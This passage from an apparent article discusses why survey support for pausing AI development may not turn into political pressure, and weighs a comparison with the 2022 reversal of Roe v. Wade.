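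The issue's low priority still makes the support less useful to campaigners. Someone who would choose a pause in a survey may not write to a legislator, change their vote, or accept slower medical progress once that trade-off becomes clear. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll together, expect this to change if the danger stops being theoretical, and Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 only became clear once it happened.

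The comparison is plausible but may make the pause campaign look stronger than it is. In 2022 Americans lost a right that many had relied on, and it was obvious which party had wanted that. The AI incidents before the September survey mostly affected companies and their computers, and few voters could have pointed to any harm they had suffered themselves.
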